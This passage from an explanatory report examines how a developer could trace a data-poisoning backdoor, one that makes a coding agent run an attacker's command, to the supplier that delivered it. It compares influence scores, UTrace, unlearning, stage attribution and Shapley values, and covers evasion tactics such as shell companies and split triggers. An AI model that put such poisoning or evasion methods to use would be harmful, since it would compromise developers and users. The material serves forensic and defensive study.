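Smaller models take less compute to retrain, but they may not learn the same behavior. The web-text backdoor that made agents run an attacker's command worked on about half of single attempts in the largest model tested, but almost never in the smallest. Retraining the smallest model without the poisoned documents would have barely changed its behavior, so the developer might have wrongly concluded that those documents didn't cause the backdoor.

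Using another model to compute the scores is also risky. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to score the code examples against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247. Secure examples outranked insecure ones about three times in four, so an investigator would have suspected mostly the wrong examples. The reverse substitution worked well, with an AUC of 0.832. Size is not a reliable basis for choosing a model either. Among Qwen models that had not trained on insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

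Small models did better at finding data that weakens safety in general. Reddy and colleagues used gradient scores from a very small model to choose a fifth of a dataset to remove. The success rate of automated jailbreaks then fell from 38% to 30% on a small Llama model and from 48% to 41% on a small OLMo model. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, but removing a random fifth lowered it to 9.7%, so the scores account for only 2.7 points of the 4.7-point drop.

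Another substitute is unlearning, which tries to make the finished model forget the suspected examples. *Poison Forensics* uses unlearning to trace poisoned data, and its method worked well on classifiers but poorly on code completion. Unlearning can also wrongly implicate harmless examples, because further training can disable a backdoor for unrelated reasons. Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor they had planted by training the model on about 100 clean examples that contradicted the planted behavior. A developer that uses unlearning should therefore make a second copy of the model forget an equal number of randomly chosen examples, and check that the backdoor still works in that copy.

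## Whether poisoned examples can be tied to one supplier

Suppose the developer of the invented coding assistant now has a list of suspicious examples, with a score for each and a signed record of who delivered it. Supporters of attribution expect that the developer can identify the responsible company simply by grouping the examples by supplier and adding up the scores. Critics reply that suppliers' data can differ for innocent reasons, and that several suppliers can share responsibility for one behavior in ways that a sum doesn't capture. They add that even a correct total shows only which supplier delivered the poison, though someone else may have inserted it.

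### Counting flags by supplier

The detector that catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 1,000 examples in a clean delivery of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 31 (the square root of 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). In Supplier D's delivery, it correctly flags 225 examples and wrongly flags about 987. The total of 1,212 is nearly seven standard deviations above the count expected from a clean supplier, so it clearly implicates D even though most of the individual flags are wrong.

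The calculation assumes that all five suppliers have the same false-alarm rate. If clean suppliers' rates range from 4% to 6%, each would draw between 800 and 1,200 flags. GradSentry's rate on clean datasets varied more widely, from 0.06% to more than 10%. A developer that expected 1,000 flags from each supplier would find an honest one with 1,200 almost as suspicious as D. And if D's clean examples triggered false alarms only 4% of the time, D would draw about 1,015 flags and would not stand out.

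The developer can reduce this problem by comparing each supplier's delivery with its earlier deliveries. If the detector flagged 5% of D's earlier deliveries and 6.1% of this one, the increase needs an explanation. But a new kind of task could also raise the rate, and a supplier that had poisoned every delivery would show no change.

Counting flags also fails when the poison is spread evenly across suppliers. With 50 poisoned examples in each delivery, each supplier's data gets only about 42 extra flags, little more than chance variation. No supplier should stand out in this case, because all five delivered the same amount of poison. An even spread suggests that the poison came from something the suppliers share, such as a subcontractor or a website, or from the developer's own systems.

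Smaller groups can make the contrast sharper. Suppose D's records attribute 250 examples to each of 80 annotators, one of whom wrote all the poison. That annotator would have about 225 flags, while the others would have 12 or 13 each. But with more groups, more honest annotators look unusual by chance. A cutoff of two standard deviations would single out about five of 200 honest annotators.

### A score for each data owner

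*UTrace* replaces these counts with a score for each data owner. Its researchers designed it for organizations, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without showing each other their data. During training, the system saves compressed gradients at several checkpoints. When someone reports a wrong prediction, it compares each training example's gradient with that prediction's gradient:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(query))

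This is the TracIn formula for a training example z, with cosine similarity (cos) in place of the dot product. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so an example can't score highly just because its gradient is large.

Averaging the scores of each owner's examples hides a small amount of poison. Suppose D's 250 poisoned examples score 0.60 on average and everyone's clean examples average 0.02. Poison is 1.25% of D's delivery, so D's average is about 0.027, compared with 0.020 for the others. Ordinary differences between suppliers could easily be larger than this gap of 0.007.

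*UTrace* therefore averages only each owner's k highest scores, with k set to 32 in most of its tests. D's 32 highest-scoring examples would all be poisoned and would average at least 0.60, while a clean supplier's might average 0.15.

The researchers tested the method on classifiers of images, film reviews and malware, usually with ten data owners, one to four of whom had poisoned data. They set the cutoff for an accusation so that only 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it when a clean model made an ordinary mistake. They compared the method with approximate unlearning, the technique that Shan and colleagues use, by making the model forget one owner's data at a time. The table gives the share of owners with poisoned data that each method accused.

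| Attack | *UTrace*, one poisoned owner | *UTrace*, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mislabeled images of one narrow group | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Subtly altered images aimed at one test image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Subtly altered images that plant a backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
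| Film reviews in a biblical style | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 4.7% |

Spreading the same poison over four owners usually made it harder to accuse any of them. In the third row, *UTrace* still ranked a guilty owner first every time, but with four poisoned owners, no score reached the cutoff for an accusation. A ranking puts someone first even when nobody has poisoned anything, so a developer that skipped the cutoff would always have a suspect.

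Unlearning had perfect results on visible triggers, but it also wrongly flagged more innocent owners. When one owner's data was poisoned, it flagged 2.5% of the innocent owners instead of the intended 0.1%. If those errors were independent, it would flag at least one of the nine innocent owners in about a fifth of investigations. *UTrace* stayed much closer to the intended rate, with a maximum of 0.4% in any test.

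One weakness is that an investigator who doesn't know the type of attack has no reliable way to choose k. In the visible-trigger attack with four poisoned owners, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the share accused from nearly 100% to under 40%. The researchers attribute such drops to clean examples diluting the score, but dilution doesn't easily explain this one, because each poisoned owner held about 625 poisoned images. Another attack was easiest to trace with k at 256.

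The tests also didn't account for differences between vendors' data, the problem that undermined the flag counts. The researchers gave all the owners nearly the same mix of data, whereas one commercial vendor might sell terminal commands and another customer service conversations. A vendor whose honest examples closely resembled the reported failure could get the highest score. The developer would need to set the cutoff using clean data from each vendor, and nobody has tested how well that works on a generative model.

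### Whether individual influences add up

Adding up influence scores assumes that examples act independently, but poisoned examples that all teach the same behavior rarely do. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the total effect of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

Summed influences can still help rank groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained simple linear classifiers. The sums mostly understated the real effects but ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.8 and 1. The researchers also estimated the influence of individual crowdworkers on a language task and found it unrelated to how many examples each had written. This suggests that the sums reflected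 more than the size of a contribution, which is encouraging for comparing suppliers.

The ranking is less reliable for more complex models and groups of similar examples, which is what poison usually looks like. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested such groups on six combinations of dataset and model, the most complex of which was a small image network. The correlation between summed influence and retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. Their method adds a term for each pair of examples:

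effect of removing a group ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the influence of example i by itself, and bᵢⱼ is positive when examples i and j push the model in similar directions. Suppose every aᵢ is 0.001 and every bᵢⱼ is 0.00004. For ten examples, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.002. For D's 250 examples, the first term is 0.25, but the second is 1.25 because there are 62,500 pairs, so adding up only the individual influences would miss five-sixths of the effect.

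The pair term improved the correlation in all six tests, by up to 0.67. But the approximation is most accurate for small changes to the model, and removing an entire backdoor may be a larger one.

Strong opposing effects within a group can also cancel, so a total near zero doesn't prove that nothing in the group matters, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. Suppose each of D's 250 poisoned examples has an influence of +0.04 on the dangerous command, and each of 1,000 clean examples from D that use the same path safely has an influence of −0.01. The total is zero, although D's poison may still have planted the backdoor. *UTrace* avoids this cancellation by using only the highest scores. A developer could also split each delivery into clusters and total each cluster separately, as Choi and colleagues do.

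### Responsibility by stage of training

If each supplier's data has its own stage of training, a developer can ask which stage caused the behavior without scoring individual examples. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's responsibility as

τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

where x is the input, θ is the finished model, θ₋ₛ is the model that would exist if stage S had not happened, and γ measures the behavior, such as how likely the model considers the dangerous command. Their AA-Score estimates τ without retraining:

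1. For each training step in the stage, record how much the step changed the model's parameters and the optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.
2. Estimate how much the later steps amplified or reduced that change.
3. Multiply what remains by the gradient of γ to get the effect on the behavior.
4. Add up the effects of all the steps in the stage.

One test resembles the situation of a developer with three suppliers. A model learned to recognize enlarged hearts from American, Spanish and Vietnamese chest X-rays, with one training stage for each country's dataset. The AA-Scores had correlations of 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 with the results of retraining without each stage. Each correlation compares test images within a stage, so it shows that the score can predict which images that stage affected most. This is not quite the same as ranking the three stages by responsibility.

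The method also treats early and late suppliers unequally. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that has this form:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛT)

D is the total size of the changes the stage made directly, T is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, η is the maximum learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and L depends on how sharply the loss and the behavior curve. Because T appears in the exponent, the limit can become very large for an early stage. A supplier whose data came first could reasonably object to being compared with one whose data came last.

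AA-Score is much less effective when poisoned examples are spread across all training batches. Zhang and colleagues planted an image backdoor in two ways. The poisoned batches stood out when each batch was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but the scores no longer gave a clear separation when every batch contained both clean and poisoned examples. The researchers recommend scoring individual examples instead.

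When the five suppliers' data is shuffled, a batch of 32 contains about six examples from each supplier, so no stage of training uses only supplier D's data. To use AA-Score, the developer would have to train on one delivery at a time and save gradients throughout training. Saving gradients made small image training runs three to six times as long, but lengthened light fine-tuning of language models by only 10% to 20%.

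*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to associate its responses with tags that name the responsible dataset, and reports accurate tracing through several stages of training. A developer could give each supplier a tag. But the model learns to predict the tags, so two suppliers with similar data might be hard to tell apart. A tag would be a useful lead that the developer would still need to confirm by retraining.

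### Removing one supplier at a time

Retraining without a supplier's data measures that supplier's effect directly, but the result can mislead when two suppliers have delivered poisoned examples. Suppose the coding assistant's backdoor needs 100 such examples, as in Boisvert and colleagues' customer service test, and both B and D delivered some.

If suppliers B and D each delivered 100 poisoned examples, removing either supplier's data leaves the other's 100, which are enough for the backdoor to work, so both suppliers look innocent. If each delivered only 50, removing either supplier's data disables the backdoor, so each looks fully responsible.

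*UTrace* includes a proof that the first problem can occur even with perfect retraining. Suppose some model fits both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, which is plausible when clean inputs never contain the trigger. That model then has the lowest possible loss on any mixture of the two. Removing one poisoned owner's data changes the proportions, but the best models stay the same as long as any poison is left. Real training doesn't always find the best model, which is why very small amounts of poison often fail.

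Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handle both cases consistently. Imagine adding the suppliers' data in some order and recording how much the attack success rate rises when supplier i's data arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average rise over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of suppliers, S runs over every group of suppliers that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of suppliers in S, and v(S) is the success rate after training on only that group's data.

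When B and D each hold enough poison for the attack to succeed, whichever is added first raises the success rate from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. When the attack needs poison from both, whichever is added second gets the credit, so each again gets ½. Suppliers A, C and E never change the success rate, so they get zero.

| Poisoned examples | Remove B or D | Train on B or D alone | Shapley values |
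|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from each | Backdoor works | Backdoor works | ½ each |
| 50 from each | Backdoor fails | Backdoor fails | ½ each |

Five suppliers form 32 groups, counting the empty one, so the exact calculation takes up to 32 training runs. Ten suppliers would need up to 1,024 runs, and 20 would need up to more than a million. Developers with many suppliers can instead average over a random sample of orderings of the suppliers. They should also repeat each run, because a backdoor near its threshold can succeed or fail by chance. With five suppliers, developers can start with fewer runs by removing each of the ten possible pairs in turn. If the backdoor disappears only when both B and D are missing, the developer has found two suppliers that removing one at a time would have missed.

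Shapley values measure contribution, which can differ greatly from fault. Clarke and colleagues created a backdoor from poisoned number sequences that had no effect until clean ones were added. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when the set contained both kinds and nearly absent when it was all poisoned. If one supplier had delivered the poisoned sequences and another the clean ones, Shapley values would attribute 36 points of the 72% success rate to each, even though the second supplier had done nothing wrong.

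A dishonest supplier could also reduce its share of the responsibility by using several company names. If a backdoor needs poison from both B and D, each has a Shapley value of ½. If D instead delivers enough poison through each of two shell companies, the backdoor needs only B and either shell. B's value then rises to ⅔, and each shell's is ⅙. The developer would have to know who owns its suppliers before dividing responsibility among them.

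Several attackers can also split a trigger among themselves. *SoK* (2026) reviews such attacks in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send only model updates. It attributes the attacks' reported advantage mainly to the attackers' greater resources. It also finds that training on the pieces produces several partly working triggers instead of one combined trigger. An investigator who tested only the complete trigger could therefore miss what each participant had planted. A developer that suspects two suppliers should test fragments of the trigger separately.

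### Resold, copied and planted data

Suppose D sold the developer 250 poisoned examples, B bought the same examples from D and resold them to the developer, and the developer kept only one copy of each. If the surviving copies are split evenly between the two supplier labels, each supplier appears to have delivered 125. Removing the examples labeled "B" wouldn't show what would have happened without B, because D delivered those texts too. To find that out, the developer has to go back to the original deliveries, leave out B's and remove the duplicates again, which leaves all 250 examples in the data, labeled "D".

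The developer should therefore record every supplier of a duplicate and each delivery date, even if it trains on only one copy. An earlier delivery date for D would suggest that B was the reseller, but both might have bought the data from a third company. Gradient scores can't show where the data came from, because identical texts get identical scores whoever delivered them.

Someone could also frame an innocent supplier by inventing a failure report, because *UTrace*, like CodeTracer, relies on honest reports. *UTrace* suggests preventing this with cryptographic commitments, which could tie a report to an answer the model really gave.

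A false report is easier to expose than real poisoned examples planted in a competitor's supply chain. If someone working for C took a job as an annotator at D and wrote the 250 examples there, the backdoor would be real, D's signature would be valid, and retraining would correctly identify D's data as the cause. Investigators might be able to trace the attack to C only through D's personnel and access records.

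A break-in at D would produce the same result on the developer's side. Copies saved at different points can show where the text changed, provided the attacker could not alter the older copies or their digests.

| What the saved copies show | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The training text differs from the delivery D signed | The developer's own systems and processing |
| The delivery differs from the text D's annotator submitted | D's systems and staff |
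| The poison is already in the annotator's submission | The annotator, a stolen account or a source the annotator copied |
| B and D delivered the same text | A shared source or a resale |

The first row matters because the developer is usually the one investigating. It has a reason to overlook its own failures, and an intruder on its servers could poison D's files after delivery. Findings from an independent examiner with access to both companies' records would be more convincing than those from either company alone.

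### What a contract or a court would need

How much the developer must prove depends on what it wants to do. It can set D's delivery aside on suspicion alone. To claim a breach of contract, it may need to show only that the delivery was defective. If D promised that its data contained no malicious examples, the signed delivery and the 250 examples might be enough, whether or not D knew about them. If D instead promised to take reasonable care, the developer would need evidence of how D had checked its data.

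A claim for damages also has to connect the examples to the harm. Retraining with and without the disputed examples is more persuasive than a score because D's expert could repeat it. To make that possible, the developer would have to share the starting model, the settings and perhaps other suppliers' confidential data.

Courts would probably treat attribution scores with caution. Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. US federal judges deciding whether to admit a scientific method consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested it and its error rate. *UTrace* reports error rates for classifiers and owners with similar data, so D could argue that those rates don't apply to a coding assistant. Choi and colleagues warn that influence estimates "should not be treated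 as definitive evidence about individual examples".

Accusing D of deliberate sabotage would require evidence of intent. Finding 250 examples that all connect the same path to the same command is suspicious, but a faulty script that generates synthetic data could copy one bad line 250 times. Investigators could check whether D sent the same examples to other customers. If only this developer received them, deliberate targeting becomes more likely, though an intruder or a dishonest employee could be responsible. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need messages, payment records and edit histories, most of which D holds. The developer's contract should therefore require D to keep such records and let an independent examiner inspect them after an incident.
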